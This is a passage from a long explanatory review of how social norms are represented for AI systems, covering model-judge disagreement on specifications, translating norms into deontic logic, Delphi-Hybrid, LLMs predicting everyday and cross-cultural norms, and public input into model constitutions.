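Entropy is 0 when all five models agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two. On the five most disputed rules, entropy was at or near its highest when the models had no interpretive instruction. Many strategies helped with a rule about not making assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. The other remedy, rewriting the rule repeatedly until different interpreters agreed on it, also reduced disagreement.

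More capable models disagree too. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) asked three leading models whether 5,000 replies complied with OpenAI's published specification for its models. Claude 4 Sonnet judged 48.1% of the replies non-compliant, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Any two of them agreed on 68% to 77% of the replies, and their agreement beyond chance was 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. Claude counted the omissions as a failure of factual accuracy, while o3 found the curriculum acceptable because it contained no falsehoods. The word "factual" has borderline cases, just as "vehicle" does. The researchers built the scenarios to force a choice between two values, so the models would presumably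 agree more often about everyday requests.

Agreement isn't always a good sign either. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 answers to a Thai bar exam. Everyone largely agreed where the rules prescribed how to mark, but where they didn't, one examiner settled on a different reading from the other two, and both readings were coherent. Of the 26 models, 22 came close to the majority's reading and none reproduced the minority's, so someone who consulted only the models would have concluded that the rule was clear.

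An American judge used a language model to look up the ordinary meaning of a disputed legal term. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises the related objection that this assumes there is one correct answer. Judges usually compare the competing definitions and justify choosing one. Crowdworkers' norms contain many disputed terms, such as "rude", so a model that always gives one confident reading can hide a disagreement that the corpus was meant to record.

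### One rule among many

A prompt often contains several norms, and each affects how a model reads the others. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six models 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's specification, either one at a time or all together. For 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the model, the verdicts differed significantly, and they were nearly always more lenient when the model saw all the rules. In one example, a chatbot tells a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted this as a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found no major violations when it saw the full list.

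If breaking one rule breaks the set, the verdict on the whole set C should equal the most severe verdict on any single rule:

Y(C) = max(Y(c₁), Y(c₂), …, Y(c₅₇))

Y is 1 for a violation, 0 for no violation and ½ for unsure. The models' answers did not satisfy this equation in roughly 10% to 30% of 500 scenarios with two rules, and in 40% to 80% with all 57 rules.

Some of that growth may come from errors adding up across rules. Suppose a model that judges one rule at a time wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report is about 4% with two rules and 68% with 57 (1 − 0.98⁵⁷). The rule-by-rule verdicts could therefore be too harsh, rather than the overall verdict too lenient, and the study has no correct answers to check them against. Many of the largest shifts also concern style rules such as "Be creative", and a sensible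 reader would not fault an answer about melatonin for being uncreative. But the models also became more lenient about some rules that OpenAI ranks as the most important, including one about preventing imminent harm.

Liao and colleagues found only partial fixes. Forcing the models to go through the rules one by one made three models more consistent and two less consistent. Training one model to match its own rule-by-rule verdicts cut its inconsistency from 71% to 38%. Rewriting the rules, partly by adding an explicit order of priority, made about a fifth of the scenarios consistent but made 4% inconsistent.

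Adding or deleting one norm in a plain-language corpus can change the effect of neighbouring norms in the prompt. Adding a rule to a formal system may change the plan, but not whether an action violates the other rules.

### What a proof covers

The best argument for formal rules is that they avoid all of this variation. Given the same labels, a formula gives the same verdict every time, on every machine, regardless of what other formulas are used with it. Hart notes that fairness is one reason to value this consistency. A judge may give the words of a criminal statute their obvious meaning, even when doing so has drawbacks, because an ordinary person would expect that meaning.

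A formal rule also has consequences that engineers can prove. Suppose a kitchen robot's program can switch the blender on only when someone has asked for it and earlyMorning is false, and switches it off as soon as earlyMorning becomes true. It follows that blenderOn and earlyMorning are never true together, whatever the user types and however cleverly they argue. Testing a language model can't establish this. If a model refuses to run the blender in 1,000 independent trials at 5am, the highest failure rate p that is still reasonably compatible with the result comes from:

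(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

This gives p ≈ 0.003. If one person in each of a million kitchens made such a request every morning, up to 3,000 blenders could still start each day. The calculation also assumes that real requests resemble those in the test, while a proof covers even requests nobody imagined.

The reply is that the proof covers only the symbols. Logic tells a judge what follows once the terms have an interpretation, but, in Hart's words, it "is silent on how to classify particulars". For the kitchen robot, a real violation requires at least one wrong label, so:

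P(blender runs in the early morning) ≤ P(a label is wrong)

The value of the guarantee therefore depends on how accurate the labels are. A clock is rarely wrong, so a proof about earlyMorning will almost always hold in the real kitchen. A symbol such as othersAsleep needs a detector that interprets sounds or pictures, and a symbol such as rude would need something much like a language model, with the same inconsistent judgments as before.

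Even with perfect labels, following a formal rule can fail to achieve its purpose. If the user switches to a food processor, blenderOn stays false and the proof still holds, but the noise wakes the neighbours. A model given the norm "it's rude to make loud noises while others are sleeping" would probably flag the food processor too, though nobody can prove that it always will.

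## Can plain-language norms be combined with logic?

Researchers have tried to combine the flexibility of plain language with the guarantees of logic in two ways. In the first, a model trained on norms judges several versions of a situation, and logic is used to resolve contradictions between its verdicts. In the second, a program translates the norm into a formula, which a logic system then applies.

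### Judging one event many times

Delphi, the model trained on crowdworkers' moral judgements, classified genocide as acceptable "if it creates jobs". Jiang and colleagues point out that people rarely make such mistakes, because they can compare the benefit of the jobs with the harm of the genocide. To imitate this reasoning, they built an extended system, Delphi-Hybrid, and demonstrated it on the event "shooting a bear to save your child".

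The system first uses a parser to separate the event's main action, "shooting a bear", from the rest, "save your child". GPT-3 paraphrases the whole event, for instance as "defending your child by shooting a bear", and filters discard paraphrases that change the meaning. Delphi then classifies each version as positive, neutral or negative. In the demonstration, it classified the whole event and shooting a bear as negative, the paraphrase as neutral, and saving your child as positive.

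Further verdicts come from hand-written rules based on ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who tried to describe the moral system that thoughtful people use implicitly. The principles include not killing, not causing pain and not deceiving. To detect whether an event involves any of them, the system uses COMET, a model trained on 1.33 million pieces of common-sense knowledge. COMET generates five guesses for each of 11 kinds of relation, including what the person wanted, what happens next and how others see the person. In the bear example, the guesses include "kills a bear" and "brave".

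A program then counts words that the researchers linked to each principle, and the rules turn these counts into verdicts. One rule makes an event neutral if signs of protecting life outweigh signs of killing. Jiang and colleagues chose Gert's principles to show that the method works, not because they endorse them, and other principles could be used instead.

Next, the system links every pair of verdicts that contradict each other. If two verdicts apply the same moral concept and conflict, the system should drop at least one. It can keep both the positive verdict on saving a child and the negative one on shooting a bear, because they concern different things.

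### Choosing which verdicts to keep

Deciding which verdicts to drop is a MAX-SAT problem, short for maximum satisfiability. A MAX-SAT solver looks for the choice that satisfies as many conditions as possible when they cannot all hold. Delphi-Hybrid maximises this score:

Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the system keeps verdict i and 0 if it drops it, and wᵢ is the weight of that verdict. The second sum covers the linked pairs. Under the condition on the right, xᵢⱼ can be 1 only if the system drops at least one verdict in the pair, so each contradiction it removes adds one point. Delphi's verdicts on the event and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, while its verdicts on parts of the event and the rules' verdicts have a weight of 1. Jiang and colleagues set these weights by trial on development data.

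Delphi wrongly rated torturing a cat "if others don't see it" as okay. Suppose the system has four other verdicts, all negative: one on the paraphrase "torturing a cat in secret", one on the part "torturing a cat", and two from different versions of the rule against causing pain. All four contradict Delphi's verdict but don't contradict one another.

| Verdicts kept | Sum of weights | Contradictions removed | Score |
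|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 9 | 0 | 9 |
| All except the two rules | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Only the verdict on the event | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| All except the verdict on the event | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The system drops Delphi's verdict on the event and classifies the torture as wrong by a majority vote among the rest. A plain vote among all five would have given the same answer, but the optimisation can change the result in closer cases. If the event also had three harmless parts with positive verdicts that contradicted nothing, a plain vote would tie four to four, and dropping the verdict on the event would leave a four-to-three majority for "wrong".

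The weights also determine how much power the rules have. Dropping Delphi's verdict on an event loses 3 points and gains 1 for each contradiction removed, so it raises the score only if at least four other verdicts contradict Delphi's. A single rule against torture could not overrule Delphi, even with a higher weight, because keeping both verdicts would still score 2 points more than dropping Delphi's. Jiang and colleagues describe the principles as top-down constraints, but in this design they are closer to extra votes. An engineer would have to change the objective and the final vote to make a ban absolute.

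A principle can also count more than once, because the researchers wrote several versions of some principles, for example one for the whole event and one for its parts. In their graph for "mass genocide for greater good", the ban on killing and the principle of impartiality each contribute two verdicts. The number of versions is an engineering choice, but it affects how much a principle counts, as a moral weight would.

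### Is the hybrid more accurate and easier to read?

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi-Hybrid on morally charged queries from Delphi's public demo that Delphi found difficult, with the majority view of five annotators as the correct answer. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points. On ordinary examples from the Norm Bank, Delphi's own training collection, it fell by 2.0 points. If q is the share of difficult queries, the two effects cancel out when:

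3.7q = 2.0(1 − q)

This gives q ≈ 0.35, so the hybrid makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about a third of the queries are the difficult kind. The hybrid could be worthwhile even below that share, since approving of genocide is much worse than misjudging a late reply to a text message. However, choosing cases that Delphi found hard favors almost any system that differs from Delphi, so the 3.7-point gain probably somewhat overstates the hybrid's advantage.

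The researchers also present the graph of verdicts as a gain in interpretability, and it does help people find errors. For example, Delphi's verdict on "mass genocide for greater good" was neutral, but its verdicts on two paraphrases and on "mass genocide" alone were negative, as were the verdicts of all the rules. Anyone who looks at the graph can see that the neutral verdict conflicts with the others. The system can also output the graph without a final verdict, which would let a person settle the contradictions.

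But the graph shows only which verdicts were selected. It doesn't explain why Delphi judged genocide neutral, because each of Delphi's verdicts is as opaque as before, and these verdicts mostly determine the result. The rules are easier to read, but they count words in another model's guesses. A list of words for killing might well match "killing time" until someone excluded it. The graph also contains no norms written by crowdworkers, so a person who traces a verdict back reaches either Delphi's weights or a keyword list.

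### Translating the norm itself

A translated norm avoids this problem because the formula itself decides the case. NormBank's entries, with their conditions joined by AND and OR, are already close to formulas. Ordinary sentences need more work, and defeasible deontic logic is a natural target because it has obligations, permissions and exceptions built in. The blender norm and the exception for a hungry patient could look like this:

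r₁: earlyMorning ⇒ [F] runBlender

r₂: patientHungry, blendedDietOnly ⇒ [P] runBlender

r₂ > r₁

[F] means "forbidden", [P] means "permitted", and the last line gives r₂ priority over r₁. A reasoning program can conclude that the blender is forbidden only if a rule forbids it and every rule for the opposite conclusion either doesn't apply or is defeated by a stronger rule. At 5am with a hungry patient, r₂ applies and defeats r₁.

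Writing such rules by hand is slow. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, cite anecdotal reports that an experienced coder can encode four or five pages of law a day. At that rate, if 30 rules-of-thumb fit on a page, Social Chemistry 101 would take one coder at least about 2,000 working days.

Horner and colleagues therefore had language models translate 22 passages on complaints from an Australian consumer code for telecommunications. The best overall result came from a version of GPT-4o that they had trained on 44 other passages. It wrote 45 rules, of which 36 fully matched one of the 52 rules that experts had written. The models always identified correctly whether something was obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and most of their errors concerned the conditions:

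- Some rules had too many conditions, too few or the wrong ones. Some joined alternatives with "and" instead of "or", a mistake that NormBank's workers could also make.
- The models used different symbols for the same fact, such as resolveIn15Days and resolvedBy15Days. A program treats these as unrelated, so a rule that uses one symbol does not respond to the other.
- Where one clause referred to another, the models made up a symbol for "has complied with clause (c)" but never connected it to the translation of clause (c). The rule was then useless because nothing could make its condition true.

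When the models were told which symbols they had already used, they reused more of them, but often in the wrong places, so the naming problem remained.

An 80% match rate is less useful than it sounds because a decision may depend on several rules. If each rule independently has an 80% chance of being right, five rules will all be right only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This estimate is somewhat too low, since some of the unmatched rules were correct and the experts had left them out. Everyday norms often need priorities between rules, such as r₂ > r₁, but the models omitted these because the passages contained few of them.

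The experts' version is only one reading of the text, because turning an ambiguous sentence into a formula means choosing one of its meanings. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders separately translated the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act into rules. Only about 3% of the rules matched in meaning. After the coders agreed on a list of terms, between 26% and 53% matched. Statutes are drafted for precision, so coders would probably disagree even more about a word like "rude".

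### Filling in what the sentence leaves out

People leave much of a norm unstated because they expect the reader to know it. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, had GPT-4.1 write out this background before translating rules into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. They used 20 rules about solid white lines on roads, taken from German court decisions. For a rule against using the oncoming lane to overtake, the model first identified the driver, the action and the prohibition. It then described the scene, including the unstated fact that the line separates opposing traffic, and finally wrote a Prolog rule with seven conditions.

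With these steps, the model translated 15 of the 20 rules correctly, compared with 12 when it translated them directly using 19 examples. A difference of three rules is too small to establish that the method is better. The written scene is still useful because a person who doesn't know Prolog can read it and notice a wrong assumption.

Zin and colleagues gave the model a list of 60 ready-made symbols and allowed it to add others. This partly solves the problem of a fixed vocabulary, but the researchers left checking the new symbols to future work. An earlier system, *TR2MTL* (2024), translates traffic rules into metric temporal logic, which can express deadlines such as "within two minutes".

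A theorem prover can automatically check some translations into logic, but a successful proof does not guarantee that the translation is faithful. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) used 103 short arguments, many of them about medical ethics. In one, a patient confused by a high fever refuses a simple treatment that would save their life. The norms are to respect autonomy and to promote wellbeing, and the conclusion is that the doctor ought to treat the patient. A language model translated each argument into logic, and a theorem prover checked whether the conclusion followed. If the conclusion did not follow, the model revised the explanation and tried again, up to three times.

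The best combination was GPT-4o with KD, a simple logic of obligation in which everything obligatory is also permitted. It reached a valid proof for 80 of the 103 arguments (77.67%). Ordinary first-order logic led to fewer syntax errors but also fewer proofs, partly because it has no built-in link between obligation and permission.

The revisions weaken this result. For the feverish patient, GPT-4o added a statement that you ought to treat when the benefit is the main consideration and the reason against treatment no longer counts, which is almost the step the proof was supposed to test. The prover can confirm that the conclusion follows from the revised norms, but a person has to decide whether the original norms justify the revision.

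### Exceptions that arrive later

A practical system has to accept exceptions one at a time, as people think of them. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) presents SocialBot, a chatbot that does this for privacy. In the paper's example, Karli says "Do not share my medical records" and later allows the system to tell her husband about her prescriptions. A language parser turns each statement into a logical frame with a context, a behaviour and an evaluation, using vocabulary from a knowledge base derived from Cyc.

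SocialBot assumes sharing is forbidden unless it can prove it is permitted. A later, narrower permission makes an exception to an earlier ban, so the husband can hear about the prescriptions but not the rest. If Karli then repeats the general ban, the repeated ban cancels the husband's exception. A narrower ban makes an exception to a broad permission, whichever came first. If a ban and a permission only partly overlap, the ban applies in the overlap. The system works out priorities that Horner and colleagues' models left out, and nobody has to edit the old norms.

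The chatbot answered all 1,536 test dialogues correctly, but the test was narrow. The researchers generated the dialogues themselves, and each was about sharing a person's likes and dislikes. In one, a user called Plato forbids the bot to tell Socrates his preferences about drinks, then allows it to share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the researchers labeled "I can't say" as the correct answer. That is the safe choice, but Plato may well have meant juice as an exception, and a person would probably ask him whether he did.

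The method would not transfer easily to a norm corpus. It ranks norms by how specific the behaviour is, not by how specific the circumstances are. In the waiter and soda example, every rule has the same behaviour, so the most recent rule would take precedence. That makes sense when one person changes their mind, but the order in which hundreds of crowdworkers submitted their entries doesn't show which rule should apply.

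### Finding a gap before it matters

Logic also lets engineers check a set of norms for problems before anyone uses it. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, show this with a home-care robot. The robot's rules use a formal language close to English, for example "when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater". *LEGOS-SLEEC*, by Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), presents a tool that helps lawyers, ethicists and other people without technical training write and check such rules.

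One of the robot's rules is to call for help within four minutes if someone is lying on the floor, unless the person does not agree. The checker found that the robot would never call for an unconscious person, who cannot agree. Correcting the rule required a new symbol, userResponsive, and a new ability for the robot, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply. The checker could detect the gap because it had a description of what the robot must remain able to do. People still had to supply that description of the robot's purpose, but doing so is much easier than listing every exception.

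The checker also found that two rules conflict when a smoke alarm goes off while a fallen person is refusing help. One requires an emergency call within two minutes, and the other forbids it. Calinescu and colleagues resolve this by shortening the ban on calling to one minute. This makes the rules consistent, but the person's refusal then counts for only a minute, even when there is no fire. Giving the fire rule priority would have changed the norm less. The checker can prove that a repair removes a contradiction, but not that the repaired norm still serves its purpose.

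### Degree, and whose norm it is

Translating norms into logic loses some of what a norm corpus records. "It's rude to make loud noises while others are sleeping" and "It is unacceptable to injure a person" both become bans with the same [F], even though crowdworkers labeled how bad an action is and how many people would agree. An engineer could turn these labels into weights like those of Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum cleaner, but a five-step scale doesn't determine how many loud noises are as bad as one injury.

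*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes fuzzy logic for rules like those of the care robot. In fuzzy logic, a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. "The noise is loud" might be true to degree 0.9 for a blender and 0.3 for a kettle. This keeps more of the original meaning, but someone has to choose the numbers, and a small change in them could reverse a decision.

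The translation can also omit who holds the norm. "It's rude" records a judgement by some crowdworkers in the United States, while [F] forbids the action, so a description has become a prescription. SocialBot avoids this by storing each user's norms separately, and a corpus could do the same for each worker or country. But Olson and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot weigh several people's norms against each other. It also treats obligations as permissions, so if Karli says that the bot must tell her children about her health, it may answer their questions but will not contact them.

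Logical notation has little effect on accuracy unless a logic program processes it. When Abrams and colleagues removed the Prolog version of each scene from their prompts and left only the English description, the language models' average accuracy stayed at about 44%.

If a logic program applies the rule, a language model can supply the facts by answering narrow questions such as "Is anyone asleep?" Engineers can test these questions one by one. This works well for a care robot with a few important rules, but a corpus with hundreds of thousands of norms would require testing a very large number of questions.

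## Do models that already predict norms still need a corpus?

When Forbes and colleagues built Social Chemistry 101, GPT-3 sometimes continued the story of the 5am blender with tears of joy. Models soon improved. In *Measuring Social Norms of Large Language Models*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 a multiple-choice test from the American school curriculum. It answered 89.4% of the questions correctly, close to the level they expected of pupils. But each question, such as which of four sentences is an example of a law, had one right answer. How rude it is to run a blender at 5am is a matter of degree, and later studies have tested whether models can estimate such degrees.

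### Predicting the average American

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) uses 555 scenarios, each pairing one of 37 behaviours, such as crying, whistling or working on a laptop, with one of 15 situations, such as a bus, a job interview or a family dinner. In January 2023, 555 Americans (the same number by coincidence) each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers later asked four language models to estimate the average rating of every scenario. The prompt described the rating scale but contained no norms.

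The table shows how far each model's estimates were from the real averages, in points on the scale, and how many participants had ratings further from the averages than the model's estimates.

| Model | Average error | People outperformed | People outperformed, whole-number estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
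| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column gives the fairer comparison, because people could only choose whole numbers. Even there, GPT-4.5 came closer to the average than 553 of the 555 participants.

This is the best evidence that implicit learning now works better than the corpora. Social Chemistry 101 gives one worker's guess about public agreement for most of its rules, while a model can estimate public opinion about a scenario that nobody has written down. The corpus may have been in the models' training data, since anyone can download it, but it would have been a tiny part of that data.

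However, the models and the people did different tasks. The models estimated the average, while each person gave their own rating. Someone who knows exactly what other people think but disagrees with them gets a poor score. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Each scenario had about 40 ratings, and the average typically had a standard error of 0.32, so:

spread of individual ratings ≈ 0.32 × √40 ≈ 2.0

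If the ratings follow a bell curve, their typical distance from the average is about 0.8 times this spread, or 1.6 points. A person who knew the norms perfectly but rated by their own ordinary opinions would therefore have more than twice GPT-4.5's error.

Strimling and colleagues reply that when people rate how appropriate it is to cry on a bus, they report their impression of a shared standard, so each rating is partly an estimate of what others think and not only a personal preference. This is plausible for crying on a bus, but less so for matters on which people know they are in a minority.

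A follow-up study, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), removed the mismatch by asking 320 people to estimate the averages too. The six models still clearly outperformed the average person, though this is a weaker result than outperforming everyone. People often gave extreme ratings even when asked to estimate an average.

### Errors that models share

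In the 2025 study, the models tended to make the same mistakes. Participants rated kissing at the movies 4.57 on average, but all four models rated it between about 6 and 7.5. The models also rated mumbling at the movies below 2, while people gave it a 4. Strimling and colleagues suggest that films and novels make kissing in cinemas look more acceptable than moviegoers find it. Mumbling sounds bad in general, but it is the considerate way to talk during a film.

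Three of the models also rated reading in church much too low. The researchers think the participants pictured people reading hymns and scripture, while the models interpreted it as reading a novel. If so, the models may encode the right norms for both kinds of reading but have misinterpreted the question. A NormBank entry would avoid the ambiguity with a constraint on what the person is reading.

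Shared errors limit how much anyone can gain by consulting several models. If n estimates each have an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The correlations between the four models' errors averaged about 0.49. At that level, averaging even an unlimited number of equally good models would reduce the typical error by only 30%, because √0.49 = 0.7. If people's errors were independent, averaging 25 of their estimates would reduce the typical error by 80%. Consistent with this, the follow-up study found that combining models helped little, combining people helped a lot, and a mixture of people and models did substantially better than either alone.

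So asking people about norms is still useful, even if each of them is a worse judge of public opinion than a model. But the benefit comes from having many people answer the same question, and a corpus in which each worker writes different rules doesn't provide that.

### Ninety societies

A model can predict American norms well without accurately predicting how norms vary across societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested four models on this variation, using a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. The survey comes from *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025). Participants rated 150 scenarios, such as arguing at a party or kissing in a public park, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The models estimated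 the average rating for every scenario in every society.

| Model | Spread between societies, as a share of the surveyed spread | Correlation with the survey across societies | Average error within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 0.85 |

The correlation measures how well a model identified which societies are more or less accepting of a scenario, averaged over all scenarios. Even Gemini's estimates account for only about a tenth of the differences between societies. Correcting for the small size of some samples raises the correlations to between 0.26 and 0.40 and the spread to about half.

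The narrow spread sounds like the more serious fault, but some caution is sensible. A forecaster who can barely tell which societies are stricter makes smaller errors by keeping the estimates close together. The figures in the table even suggest that the models were not cautious enough. When a model puts two societies one point apart, the gap to expect in the survey is roughly:

correlation × (surveyed spread ÷ model's spread)

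For GPT-5 this is 0.27 ÷ 0.49, or about 0.55 points, and for the other models it is between 0.5 and 0.7. Telling a model to exaggerate cultural differences would therefore make its estimates worse. The models mainly lack information about which societies differ on which behaviours.

The models predicted norms better for some behaviours than for others. The correlation between GPT-5's predictions and the survey was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues found that models did better on behaviours that people object to as vulgar, perhaps because people write more about how cultures differ on them.

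Many existing collections of norms by country consist of memorable etiquette, such as the Chinese rule against standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice, and models have probably been trained on text about it. Models are worse at predicting how much people in each society mind someone talking in a particular place. Such differences of degree are hard to write as rules, so survey ratings may capture them better than sentences.

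When the researchers prompted the models in the local language, the correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12. But none of the models, in English or Arabic, reproduced the differences between Algerians' and Saudis' answers to the same Arabic questionnaire. According to PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, another research team found that models underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations even in local languages.

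When the prompt didn't name a society, each model's estimates were closest to its own estimates for the United States, or second closest in one case. They were less close to Americans' actual survey answers, which ranked between fourth and 24th closest among the 90 societies. By default, then, these models apply their own estimates of American norms, which differ somewhat from the norms Americans reported.

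The survey is an imperfect standard because it used convenience samples, in which on average 70% of participants were students. However, asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its correlation with the students' ratings, from 0.28 to 0.30. All four models have successors that may do better.

### Knowing a norm and acting on it

Rating scenarios is also an artificial task. People more often ask a chatbot what to do, and its advice may not match the ratings it would give. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) studied advice using *Sara og Monopolet*, a Danish radio programme in which three guests discuss listeners' dilemmas. In one dilemma, a woman's partner keeps going for walks with an ex-girlfriend and mentions it only when asked. The researchers extracted 3,023 dilemmas and the panels' advice from recordings, then asked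 models the same questions in Danish.

Another program split each answer into separate actions, such as "tell him how you feel", and noted whether the speaker advised or discouraged them. It then looked for actions that appeared in both the model's answer and the panel's. If A is the number of matches on which they agree, C the number on which they take opposite sides, and S the number of actions in an answer, the two scores are:

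stated agreement = A / (S_model + S_panel)

explicit agreement = A / (A + C)

Suppose the model and the panel each mention eight actions, agree on four and disagree on one. Stated agreement is 4/16, explicit agreement is 4/5, and their average is 0.525. Real models scored about the same. Mistral Small 3.2, an open model with 24 billion parameters, scored highest, at 0.568, ahead of GPT-5 at 0.521.

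These scores understate agreement. If each action can match only one other, two identical answers get a stated agreement of 0.5, so the highest possible average is 0.75. The formula also favours short answers. If the model in the example had listed 16 actions instead of eight, with the same matches, its average would have fallen to 0.48. Mistral Small gave shorter answers than the larger Mistral model, so its lead may have more to do with length than with knowledge of Danish norms. The guests also had to be entertaining and avoid offending a national audience, and another panel would surely have given somewhat different advice.

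Kostiuk and colleagues' measure can't distinguish a model that doesn't know a norm from one that knows it and gives different advice. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026), a benchmark of group chats, comes closer. A model joins a conversation whose members follow a norm that nobody states. In some groups, people answer yes-or-no questions with only "yes" or "no". In others, they respond to bad news with a practical suggestion instead of sympathy. Each transcript has 20 to 34 messages and shows members following the norm two or three times. The model then writes the next message, and another model judges whether it fits the norm.

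Eight models followed the norm in an average of 33% of the 38 scenarios when given an ordinary prompt. Hinting that the chat might contain a repeated pattern or norm raised the average to 46%, but the effect depended heavily on the model.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% |
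| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 26.3% |

Gemini and Claude Fable 5 could evidently infer most of the norms but didn't apply them without the hint. In a separate test, when the researchers told models to find similar earlier messages and imitate the replies, scores came close to the maximum. This fits Zhao and colleagues' earlier result, in which models mostly failed to detect that a norm applied.

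Winiarek and colleagues kept only scenarios in which a Gemini model broke the norm when it saw no examples, so the 33% doesn't estimate how often models break norms in ordinary chats. The judge was also rather strict. In a sample of 100 replies, it accepted 29, while a person accepted 38.

A general corpus such as Social Chemistry 101 would not have helped much here, because its contributors could not have known that this group of friends dislikes sympathy. A sentence about the group in the prompt probably would have helped, and a group needs only a handful of such sentences.

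A chatbot might reasonably decline to follow some of the norms in the test. In two scenarios, the group answers bad news with sarcastic enthusiasm. A model that instead replies kindly fails the test, though not everyone would call that a mistake. Winiarek and colleagues themselves warn that models that adapt better could also adopt a group's harmful habits.

### Choosing which norms should bind

Developers can't determine which norms a model ought to follow by improving how well it predicts norms. Talat and colleagues pointed out this gap between descriptive and prescriptive statements in Delphi. Somebody has to choose the norms, and AI companies usually do so by writing a constitution or a specification for their models.

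In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) let members of the public write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited 1,002 American adults who had read about generative AI and discussed it with family or friends. The sample was otherwise representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements, and could propose their own rules after casting at least 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

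Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and proposals that training could not carry out, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". This left 275 statements. The researchers ranked these by a measure called group-aware consensus. A program sorts the participants into groups with similar voting patterns, in this case two, and the score of a statement s is:

consensus(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

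The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each. If 98% of a large group and 50% of a small one agree with a statement, and the small group makes up a tenth of the participants, overall support is 93%, but the score is 0.49 and the statement fails. This rule protects minorities better than the majority votes in some norm corpora, but only if their members vote alike often enough for the program to find them.

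The researchers chose the cut-off to give the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. They merged similar statements and rewrote them as training instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". In the training method, Constitutional AI, a grading model picks whichever of two answers better fits a principle, and the chatbot learns to produce answers like the ones it picks. Anthropic published the result as *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023).

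Roughly half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on being accessible to people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution, with everything else the same. The two models did equally well at mathematics and language tasks, and human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The model with the public constitution scored lower for social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It also explained why the moon landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

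These effects are sensible, but they don't show that the model followed the public's principles, and Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether it did. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's post about the same project, the researchers say they were probably wrong to train both models on the same prompts, because some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts. For example, a principle about accessibility has little effect if hardly any of the training prompts involve a disabled person.

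In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI consulted the public about examples instead of rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several sensitive questions and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's guidelines for how its models should behave, and its rankings matched people's about 80% of the time. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. Researchers and models used these disagreements to propose changes to the Model Spec, and OpenAI adopted some of them after an internal review.

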